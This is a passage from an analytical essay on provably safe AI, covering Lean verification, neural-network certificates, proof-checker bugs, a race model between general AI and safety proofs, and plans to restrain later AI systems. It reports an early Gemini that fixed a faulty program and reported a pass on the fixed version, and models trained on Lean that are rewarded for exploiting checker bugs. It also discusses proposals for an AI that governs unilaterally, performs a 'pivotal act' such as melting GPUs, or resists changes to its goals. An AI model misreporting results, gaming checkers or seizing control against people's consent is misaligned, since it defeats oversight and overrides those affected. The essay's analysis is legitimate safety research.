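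The Lean figure soon looked out of date. For an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the same Lean problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of them.

The rise from 27 to 95 per cent exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. Yao used only 423 of the original problems and gave the models much more help. The older GPT-5 had scored 22.5 per cent on those problems in the original study. GPT-5.4 scored 24.6 per cent when Yao ran it in nearly the original way, with five attempts and no reasoning before it answered, so almost all of the gain came from using the model better.

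Yao let the model reason, search Lean's library of proved theorems, and see its earlier attempts and the checker's error messages. The model solved 60 per cent of the problems within 10 calls and 95 per cent within 50. The hardest group was 62 programs for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. GPT-5.4 solved only 19 per cent of these within 10 calls and 32 per cent within 20, but 87 per cent within 50. A more elaborate system, in which one agent assigned others different strategies to try, solved only 68 per cent of all the problems within 50 calls.

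The cost was tiny compared with seL4's. Yao estimated that the 10-call run over all 423 problems cost about $65, or roughly 25 cents per problem solved, on favourable assumptions about reusing text. But the programs were small and had few dependencies, and every problem came with its specification already written.

Yao's thesis leaves out most of the benchmark's Lean collections because their specifications were translated automatically from informal documents or Python code, or came partly from code gathered from GitHub. An AI could score highly on those collections by proving many statements that nobody wanted proved.

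People also have to make sure that the proof is about the program they actually run. In one trial, researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program first, tested the corrected version and reported a pass. An AI that translates existing software into Lean could make a similar correction, and the proof checker could not detect it.

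Larger projects should show how well the method works on real software. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal, and ARIA is funding tools that could help with systems of that size.

### Three famous theorems

AI has already written much longer proofs in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

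For those two theorems, the agents had human proofs to work from. The Riemann hypothesis had no proof until Alpöge's, which is 17 million lines long, 85 times the length of the seL4 proof. Five days after he released it, a 76,000-line version appeared. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's checks, which confirmed the shorter version too. That version is less than half as long as the seL4 proof, so the number of lines is a poor guide to how hard something is to prove. Still, the amount of proof that large software needs no longer looks like the main obstacle to verifying it.

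The main obstacle is deciding what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians can define every term from a few axioms, and nothing that happens in the world can change whether it's true. The classification of finite simple groups takes longer to state, because it says that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Somebody has to define each of these correctly in Lean, but the number of definitions is finite.

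A list of rules for safe conduct might not reduce to a few axioms that everyone accepts. For example, the rule "Never cut anyone" forbids surgery. If we make an exception for surgeons, the rule permits operations that the patient has refused. If we require consent, we have to define consent for children, unconscious people, and people whom the AI itself has persuaded. Each exception adds more words that need defining. People also disagree about some of the answers, whereas mathematicians agree on what a whole number is.

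### What a certificate says about a network

Because a neural network can have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), researchers have concentrated on proving simple claims about what it does near a particular input.

The usual claim is about robustness. Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, and let f_c(x) be the score that the network gives to the label c. A robustness certificate for the label "cat" says that

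f_cat(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j, whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The certificate guarantees that the network will still call the picture a cat if no number in it changes by more than ε. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible pictures, far too many to test. But the certificate doesn't establish that the original picture shows a cat, or what the network will do with pictures that aren't very close to it.

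To prove such a claim, a verifier works out the range of values each neuron can output. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and passes it to two neurons. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs −x if x is negative, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method passes a range through each layer. Since x is between −1 and 1, A is between 0 and 1, and so is B. This only shows that their total is between 0 and 2, which isn't good enough. The method doesn't account for A and B depending on the same x, which means they can't both be 1 at once.

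A better method keeps track of x by putting a straight line above each neuron's output. For x between −1 and 1, A is never more than (x + 1)/2, and B is never more than (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels out:

A + B ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The total never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. If x is positive, B is 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, A is 0 and the total is again at most 1. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 neurons could produce about a billion. The error in the bounds also builds up, because each layer starts from the bounds on the previous one. If the error doubled at every layer, 12 layers would multiply it by about 4,000.

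### How large a network people can verify

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools combined straight-line bounds with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

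Verification tools have become much better at older problems. One set of problems concerns 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some claims took days and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of about two minutes per claim, and found that 47 were false. This is probably the most useful kind of result, because the claims cover whole ranges of flight conditions and the counterexamples show engineers exactly where the advice goes wrong.

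The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some claims allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 numbers in the picture.

Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The competition's two image-reading transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The problem-setters had deliberately made them small and simplified their design, and the networks labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims about these networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the problem-setters had removed nearly all the claims they could show to be false, so this set would rarely expose a tool that accepted false claims. ACT had also lost points for ten wrong or unsupported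 answers on other problems.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe one network that labelled 84 per cent of pictures correctly. It was provably robust on 66 per cent when each number in a picture could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent.

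The competition's closest test to verifying a chatbot used sentences in which people asked whether they were talking to a robot, or asked for medical advice. A language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorted the results into two classes. The tools had to prove or disprove claims that rewording a sentence wouldn't change its class. The best tools settled all 1,080 claims and found 662 of them false. Proving every claim true would still have verified only the small network, because nobody tried to verify the language model that produced the numbers.

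*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify a whole language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. The goal is to guarantee that tiny changes to the numbers representing a text won't change which of 50,257 possible words or word fragments GPT-2 picks next. In one test, the method certified 54 per cent of cases, but when the researchers tried random changes, they found that some of the certified bounds were too narrow. A larger safety margin removed the failures they had found and lowered the success rate to 40 per cent. This is good evidence of robustness, but it is weaker than a proof because the researchers adjusted the margin to remove failures they had already seen.

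Leading companies now rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. It is more than 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and about 13 million times the size of the competition's larger transformer. Better methods and faster computers will narrow this gap, but a robustness certificate for Kimi K2 would prove only that its next word is stable under tiny changes to its input, which could easily be true of an AI with terrible aims.

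### Shorter proofs from understanding

The competition's verifiers can check a network without an explanation of why it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network could make proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

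There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This counts as a proof, but a fifth number in the list would make it at least 64 times as long. Gross and colleagues therefore looked inside the networks and found that they use a simple method. Each network gives larger numbers more attention weight, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

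This made much shorter proofs possible. One proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the worst results to set a limit on errors for all other lists. Another relies on more of the explanation and requires even less checking.

| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Use the network's main parts and ignore order | About 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
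| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is incomplete, and the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each push a score up or down by 1. If they act independently, they will mostly cancel out and move the score by about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained noise as a key challenge, and the problem could easily get worse in networks with many layers. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero.

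The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a network that is right at least 95.3 per cent of the time could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. That error rate may be acceptable for picking the largest number, but a safety claim often has to cover rare cases too.

The method may be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying AI. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a good explanation should produce a short proof with a strong guarantee. Researchers who think they have worked out what part of a network does could use the method to see how much their explanation leaves out.

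### When the checker is wrong

Verifiers are themselves programs and have bugs. One tool in the 2026 competition lost points for 955 wrong or unsupported answers, partly because of a late mistake in how it reported counterexamples. The winner lost points for one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, lost none, although an AI wrote it in two months under the direction of two researchers. Many of these tools also treat arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

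Lean already works that way, but its core checker enforces complicated rules, and people are still working out a full mathematical account of them. The rules for data types that refer to themselves are especially tricky. A mistake involving those rules let somebody produce a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, though reviewers could see it was a cheat.

A single bug that lets a proof checker accept a contradiction can make every proof it checks worthless. If the checker accepts that 0 = 1, we can multiply both sides by any number to show that the number equals 0, so all numbers are equal. The rules of logic then let us prove anything else, including that an AI is safe. Agda, a proof language, has had more than 80 reports of bugs that allowed a contradiction, and nine were still open at one count.

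Such bugs rarely troubled mathematicians, who had no reason to look for them. AI companies have changed this by using Lean to train their models, since it checks each answer automatically. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, it also rewards the model for finding a bug that makes Lean accept a false one.

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof would go unexposed for at least 48 hours. One is a researcher in formal methods and security, and the other writes and reviews software for Lean's mathematical library. The researcher wins if someone posts such a proof within a year. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on the proof, and it must pass Comparator, a tool that checks whether an untrusted proof establishes exactly the requested statement. A subtle mistake in the statement would count, and so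 would a bug in Lean. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

The researcher expects commercial pressure to push companies to train models on Lean, and points out that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. Models are also getting better at finding flaws, and the researcher has learned from experience in computer security not to assume that anyone has found them all.

The Lean programmer agrees with most of this, and expects more bugs and AI systems that exploit them. But the programmer thinks cheating can be detected, because a trick that gets past one checker tends to fail in another, or when somebody examines the proof in a different way. Lean can also export a finished proof as a plain file that can't run any code, so people can study it safely. The programmer concedes that these arguments barely apply to mistakes in the statement being proved.

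Both are discussing proofs that experts have reason to examine closely. A false proof about prime numbers does little harm if somebody finds the flaw three days later. A gatekeeper that approves an AI's actions might accept thousands of proofs a day, with no expert reading any of them, and the AI would act on each one immediately. Even if the programmer wins the bet, a gatekeeper would need several independent checkers that work without human help.

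## Which is harder to build: general AI or provable safety?

The plan to prove a design safe and build it first works only if somebody finishes the proof before anyone reaches general AI without one. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re*, an email answering the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, warned that even people who didn't understand what they were doing might "brute-force AI" with enough computing power, but said that Friendliness "cannot be brute-forced."

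A brute-force search tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that score best, so it needs a trustworthy score. Ability is fairly easy to score, because anyone can see whether a program wins at chess or passes an exam. Nobody has a trustworthy score for friendliness, which would have to distinguish a kind AI from one that only behaves kindly during the test.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping chance mutations that helped animals breed, with no theory of how minds work. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that engineers could therefore expect to match human intelligence before long. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible well before people managed it.

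In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that if a blind process produced intelligence, designing it can't be terribly hard, so clever engineers will probably find a way too. The second is that engineers could produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on a very fast computer.

We can estimate the computing power the second version needs. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵, erring on the high side. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than life, which takes 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how much detail the neuron model needs. The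 fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century of progress at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵ and barely reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of this effort, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and much of it went into things like immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would cut the effort by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. If 10³⁷ were cut by a factor of 10²⁵, a supercomputer could have done the job in 2012, but with a cut of only 10⁵ it looks hopeless.

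Both versions also assume that intelligence evolved fairly easily, but the fact that humans exist alone doesn't show this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering how hard it was would live on one of those planets.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Some think people should favour theories on which more observers like themselves exist. If easy and hard evolution started out equally likely, this would make easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, almost regardless of what biologists find. Others think people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. People then can't infer from their own existence how hard intelligence was to evolve, but they can still learn something from abilities that humans didn't need. Suppose echolocation, which bats use to hunt, exists either on 1 per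 cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Humans could have evolved without bats, so if the two possibilities started out equally likely, finding echolocation on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first.

Octopuses provide similar evidence about intelligence. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet they have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants are clever too. But all of these animals inherited a nervous system from that ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so evolving one could have taken extraordinary luck, as could the step from a clever animal to a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the ways it could have been hard. The argument should therefore make people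 somewhat more confident that general AI is feasible.

Humans are a working example of general intelligence, which gives engineers confidence that general AI can be built. They have no such example of the provably safe AI Yudkowsky wanted to build, because evolution never produced a mind with a proof about its own aims.

### Computing power or new ideas

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that Bostrom shares Yudkowsky's worry that faster computers reduce the understanding people need to build AI. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. He pointed out that even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date, because nobody knows the current minimum.

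A faster computer can make up for a lack of understanding more on some problems than on others. If one method is a thousand times slower than another, a thousand times as much computing makes them equally fast. But in a blind search for a proof written in a two-symbol alphabet, each extra symbol of length doubles the work, so a million times as much computing only lets the search reach proofs about 20 symbols longer.

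In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" and would need new insight. They didn't expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to solve it. If they were right, cheap computers would accumulate while researchers looked for the right algorithms. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls this a "computing overhang". Whoever found the algorithms could then run so many copies of the AI that the copies would soon outnumber people.

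Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar forecast in January 2016. He thought general AI was a long way off, and that people were wrong to expect it from cheaper computing, because "we fundamentally do not understand how general learning works". The novelist Hertling objected in a blog post (2016) that this misrepresented the importance of Moore's Law.

If AI did depend on deep understanding, careful theorists would have a decent chance of building it first. In a passage Hibbard quoted, *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to handle friendliness well. A theory of friendliness that kept an AI's aims stable might also help the AI improve faster, because an AI that could prove its changes correct would waste less time on changes that broke it.

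Trusting a method that nobody understood looked like a poor alternative. Yudkowsky (2006) recalled that some early researchers had expected a layered neural network to become intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts the network to reduce its errors. He thought this approach was more like alchemy than civil engineering.

### How capable AI arrived

The approach of building AI without a theory of the mind has more or less prevailed. Today's leading models are enormous neural networks that companies train by backpropagation. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running study of AI at Stanford, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton's view that general methods using a lot of computation are the most effective "by a large margin". Championship chess and Go programs work without strategies written for those games, and in speech recognition,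 statistical methods have steadily replaced those based on linguistics.

AI models have become very general. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised AI, though they had some help from specialised models. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Nobody has a proof about the aims of any of these models. Shane Legg, who warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that friendliness would take longer than general AI, now gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

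Computing power has grown faster than Moore's Law alone would explain. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The chips have improved, but companies are also buying far more of them. Hibbard predicted this spending fairly well in 2003, when he wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on wealthy organisations' five-billion-dollar computers, not on researchers' desktops.

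Even so, companies haven't come close to rerunning evolution. A million chips that each did 10¹⁶ calculations per second would manage 10²² in total, a billion times less than the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Engineers got round this partly by training networks on text people had already written, so the networks could learn from the products of human intelligence instead of evolving it from scratch. The looser version of the evolution argument, that intelligence couldn't be too hard for engineers to reach somehow, has therefore held up much better than the version that estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution.

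Zuckerberg was right that nobody understood general learning, and people still understand it poorly, but he was wrong to infer that general AI must be far away. Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute had been more careful in 2010. They weren't confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but they didn't rule it out, and they listed faster hardware and enormous datasets among the advantages that earlier AI researchers had lacked. The hardware overhang they feared has been smaller than expected, because AI companies use new chips as they arrive instead of leaving them idle until a breakthrough. Part of that worry remains, though, because the hardware that trains a model can also run many copies of it.

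### How far "brute force" fits

"Brute force" describes the scale of today's training fairly well, but not the methods. Blindly trying different settings for a network's parameters would get nowhere, because even a million parameters with two possible values each have 2^1,000,000 combinations. Engineers could instead nudge one parameter at a time and see whether the errors fell, but a network with a trillion parameters would then need about a trillion trials for each small improvement. Backpropagation works backwards from the errors to calculate which way to adjust every parameter at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times.

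MIT Technology Review traces that idea's influence to a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, and quotes a psychologist who says that all of deep learning is based on the idea. Hinton later gave four reasons why neural networks had taken so long to work well. He said the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers were millions of times too slow, which are problems of scale. He also said researchers set the starting values of the parameters in a stupid way and used the wrong kind of artificial neuron, which are problems of technique.

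Good ideas still seem hard to replace with more computing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The test covered only one method, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that the 2010 emphasis on insight had some merit.

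The institute was wrong about the kind of insight needed. Researchers needed ideas about how to train networks, but they could keep whatever worked without knowing why it worked or how the finished network thinks. The 2006 chapter quite accurately described how researchers with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works" might accumulate working algorithms. A proof about an AI's aims requires the understanding that these researchers could do without, which is the best reason to think that provable safety is harder to build than general AI.

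Some hoped that safety theory would speed up AI, but MIRI's work on self-modification seems to have played little part in building today's models. Another kind of alignment research did help. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used this approach to turn networks that predicted text into useful chatbots. This training made the models more helpful and better behaved, but it didn't bring a proof of friendliness any closer.

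### A simple race

Yudkowsky thought brute force would also gain more from a growing economy. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, he argues that friendly AI depends on a long series of insights, each building on earlier ones, so extra researchers can't speed it up much. He argues that unfriendly AI is easier to "cobble together" from pieces that many people make at the same time. He therefore wished for slower growth, so that the deadline might be 2055 rather than 2035. Commenters replied that researchers can split up even work that depends on a series of insights, and that slowing both projects equally wouldn't change which one finished first.

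In a simple model with invented figures, general AI takes 20 years on average and a provably safe design takes 60. Neither project affects the other, and each project's chance of success stays the same from year to year until it succeeds, which makes the waiting times exponential.

At any moment, general AI is three times as likely to arrive next as the provable design, so the design comes first with probability 0.25. If the average waits are a years for general AI and d years for the design, the formula is

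P(design first) = a/(a + d) = 20/80 = 0.25.

For the design to win by at least five years, general AI must also stay away for five years after the design is ready. In this model its average wait is still 20 years at that point, so the chance is

0.25 × e^(−5/20) = 0.19.

| Average wait for general AI | Average wait for a provable design | Chance the design comes first | Chance it is first by at least five years |
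|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 25 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 40 years | 120 years | 25 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 40 years | 60 years | 40 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 20 years | 30 years | 40 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 10 years | 15 years | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |

The second row shows an economy in which everything takes twice as long. The commenters were right that this doesn't change the odds of the proof coming first, though it makes a long lead slightly more likely. To improve the proof's chances much, somebody has to slow down general AI in particular or speed up work on the proof.

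According to another comment, a discovery that sped up friendly AI twice as much as AI in general would probably still be a bad idea unless friendly AI required it. In the last row, general AI arrives twice as fast and the provable design four times as fast, and the design's chances improve. They wouldn't improve if both projects took exactly their average times, because general AI would still come first, in ten years instead of twenty. Whether to publish such a discovery therefore depends partly on how unpredictable the two projects' completion times are.

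The model probably overstates the provable design's chances, because it assumes that a single breakthrough is enough to finish it. If each project instead needs ten breakthroughs in sequence, with the same average totals of 20 years for general AI and 60 for the provable design, the race is like a match to ten points in which the design has a 25 per cent chance of winning each point. Its chance of coming first then falls from 25 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, because a weak player is far less likely to win a long match than a single point. If Yudkowsky was right that friendliness needs a long series of insights, his plan needed a very early start or a lot of help.

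### Proofs that wait for capable AI

AI has started to help with the work on provable safety, which was supposed to come first. Models now write proofs that would have taken people years, so the two projects are no longer independent.

AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it could be quite inaccurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

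Suppose general AI arrives in exactly 20 years, while a provable design would take human researchers 60 years on average. The chance of finishing the design in time is 1 − e^(−20/60), or 28 per cent. Now suppose AI makes the work 20 times as fast for the last three years. Those three years count as 60, which makes 77 years of work when added to the first 17. The chance rises to 1 − e^(−77/60), or 72 per cent, but most of the work happens when general AI is nearly complete.

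But the same AI would probably speed up the last stretch of general AI too. If that stretch took nine months instead of three years, the faster work would add only 15 years' worth, and the chance would fall to 41 per cent. Work on proof can also help general AI directly. ARIA plans to release its proof tools openly, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with them, as they already do with Lean. Dalrymple calls this a win-win because better models will make the tools more useful, but the benefit is less clear for anyone who wants the proof to come first.

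A bigger uncertainty is whether AI can speed up the whole job. Brute force works well for finding proofs because the checker can reliably tell whether a proof is valid, but there is no such check for deciding what to prove. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks people can verify and on open-ended ones. Suppose 20 of the 60 years are for writing proofs, and 40 are for working out what friendliness means and designing an AI that could have it. If AI finished the proofs overnight but couldn't help with the rest, 40 years of work would remain.

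A strict rule against building highly capable AI before the proof is finished would therefore forbid the tool most likely to find the proof. A more practical rule would let AI become capable enough to help, then pause its development until the proof is finished. In this model, a five-year pause gives human researchers working alone an 8 per cent chance of finishing a design that would take them 60 years on average. If AI makes all the work 20 times as fast, the same pause gives them an 81 per cent chance.

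A late pause could thus be worth far more than an early one, but it would be harder to arrange. Companies would have to stop when general AI was almost within reach, and the AI helping with the proof might already be capable enough to be dangerous. Companies would also need to recognise the right moment to pause, which is hard when a model can be excellent at proofs but poor at judging what is worth proving.

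## Could the first safe system restrain later ones?

Even if a provably safe AI came first, somebody could build a dangerous one a few months later. The safe AI, or the people in charge of it, would have to prevent that for as long as anyone could still try. A proof that an AI behaves well doesn't give it the power or the right to stop other people's projects.

### Four ways to do it

The most ambitious way to restrain later systems is to let the first safe AI govern on its own judgement, as MIRI originally planned. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts from late 2008, Yudkowsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top, such as a world government with its own army or an unrivalled superintelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that a good singleton would set up a world with better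 rules, fade into the background, and vanish once people no longer needed it.

This AI would have to become far more capable than everyone who might oppose it, and nobody outside the project would vote on it beforehand. Yudkowsky thought this would still be fair because the AI would take its aims from the wishes of all humanity. He compared it to dividing a pie into equal shares when you could have kept it all. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would see the attempt as "an act of war against them". Proof is needed most for this kind of AI, since nobody could correct it afterwards.

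By about 2015, people at MIRI were thinking more about a task AI that would carry out a single pivotal act. Their usual example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one participant recalls suggesting that an AI could make billions of dollars instead, and being told that the act had to be much bigger than that. A task AI would be much less efficient than an unrestricted one, so its builders would need a big lead in ability. They would probably act without permission, because few governments would let anyone destroy their data centres.

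Dai objects that the race would restart the next day, with everyone making new GPUs. Epoch AI's figures, which show chip sales doubling about every nine months, support this. When sales double steadily, each doubling period adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined. If the AI destroyed every chip but left the factories alone, they would replace the chips in about nine months at the normal rate of growth. To delay the race for decades, the AI would have to keep watching the factories, so a single act would not be enough. Yudkowsky used melting GPUs only as a stand-in for the act he had in mind, which he kept private, but Dai suspects that act has similar problems.

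A task AI has one job, and people might be able to switch it off when the job is done. Proof is therefore less essential for a task AI than for an AI that governs, and MIRI was willing to accept less than a formal proof.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an "AI Nanny" about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, ending disease and scarcity, and avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would resist changing its goals or quickly becoming more intelligent, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, an academic version of the proposal, also considers a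 Nanny that permanently prevents superintelligence.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with technology, and that people will get worse at monitoring those groups. He accepts that installing an AI Nanny would require either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting unilaterally.

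Goertzel considers a Nanny much easier to build than Friendly AI because it wouldn't radically redesign itself. That is an advantage, but the Nanny would have to behave well for a very long time. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, the chance over 200 years would be 18 per cent. It would also have to predict what people would oppose if they were better informed, which is much of what made Yudkowsky's specification so hard to write. Goertzel was also assuming an AI with explicit goals. He conceded that "nannifying" an AI might be a more serious problem if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked, as is the case with today's neural networks.

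Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which chips run only programs with safety proofs, so that the restraint is in the hardware instead of in a powerful AI. They compare this to requiring drug companies to satisfy regulators before selling a drug, except that the chips would enforce the rule automatically. The standard would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then GPUs, the factories that make them and their suppliers.

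This doesn't require any single project to have a lead, but governments and chip makers around the world have to agree. Old chips are a limited problem because their share of computing power would shrink quickly. If every new chip followed the standard from today and sales kept doubling every nine months, old chips would provide only about 6 per cent of the total after three years. But that would still be as much computing power as the whole world has now, and somebody could use it to train a dangerous model.

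It's also hard to decide what standard the chips should enforce. A weak one would let almost anything run, but a strict one would ban today's leading models, because nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do. Governments would find a strict standard about as hard to agree on as an international halt.

| Method | Ability needed | Lead needed | Whose consent it needs | Need for proof |
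|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that governs on its own judgement | Far beyond all rivals together | Long enough to become unbeatable | Nobody's beforehand | Greatest, since nobody could correct it |
| Task AI and a pivotal act | Superhuman at a few tasks | Long enough to finish the act | Probably nobody's | High, though less than a formal proof might do |
| AI Nanny | Somewhat above human, with surveillance and robots | It must come before anything smarter | Powerful governments', unless one party acts alone | High, because it may run for 200 years |
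| Hardware that demands proofs | AI that can write the proofs | None for any one project, but time to replace old chips | Governments' and chip makers' | Essential, because the chips check nothing else |

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

An AI could govern, or carry out a pivotal act without permission, only if its makers were well ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement combining published research with a few deep insights of its own to build an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

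Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving each other. It keeps the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community.

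Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't help enough in making better tools. An AI that improved itself would become cleverer, which a better computer mouse doesn't do for its inventor. He preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human intelligence, which left other apes far behind.

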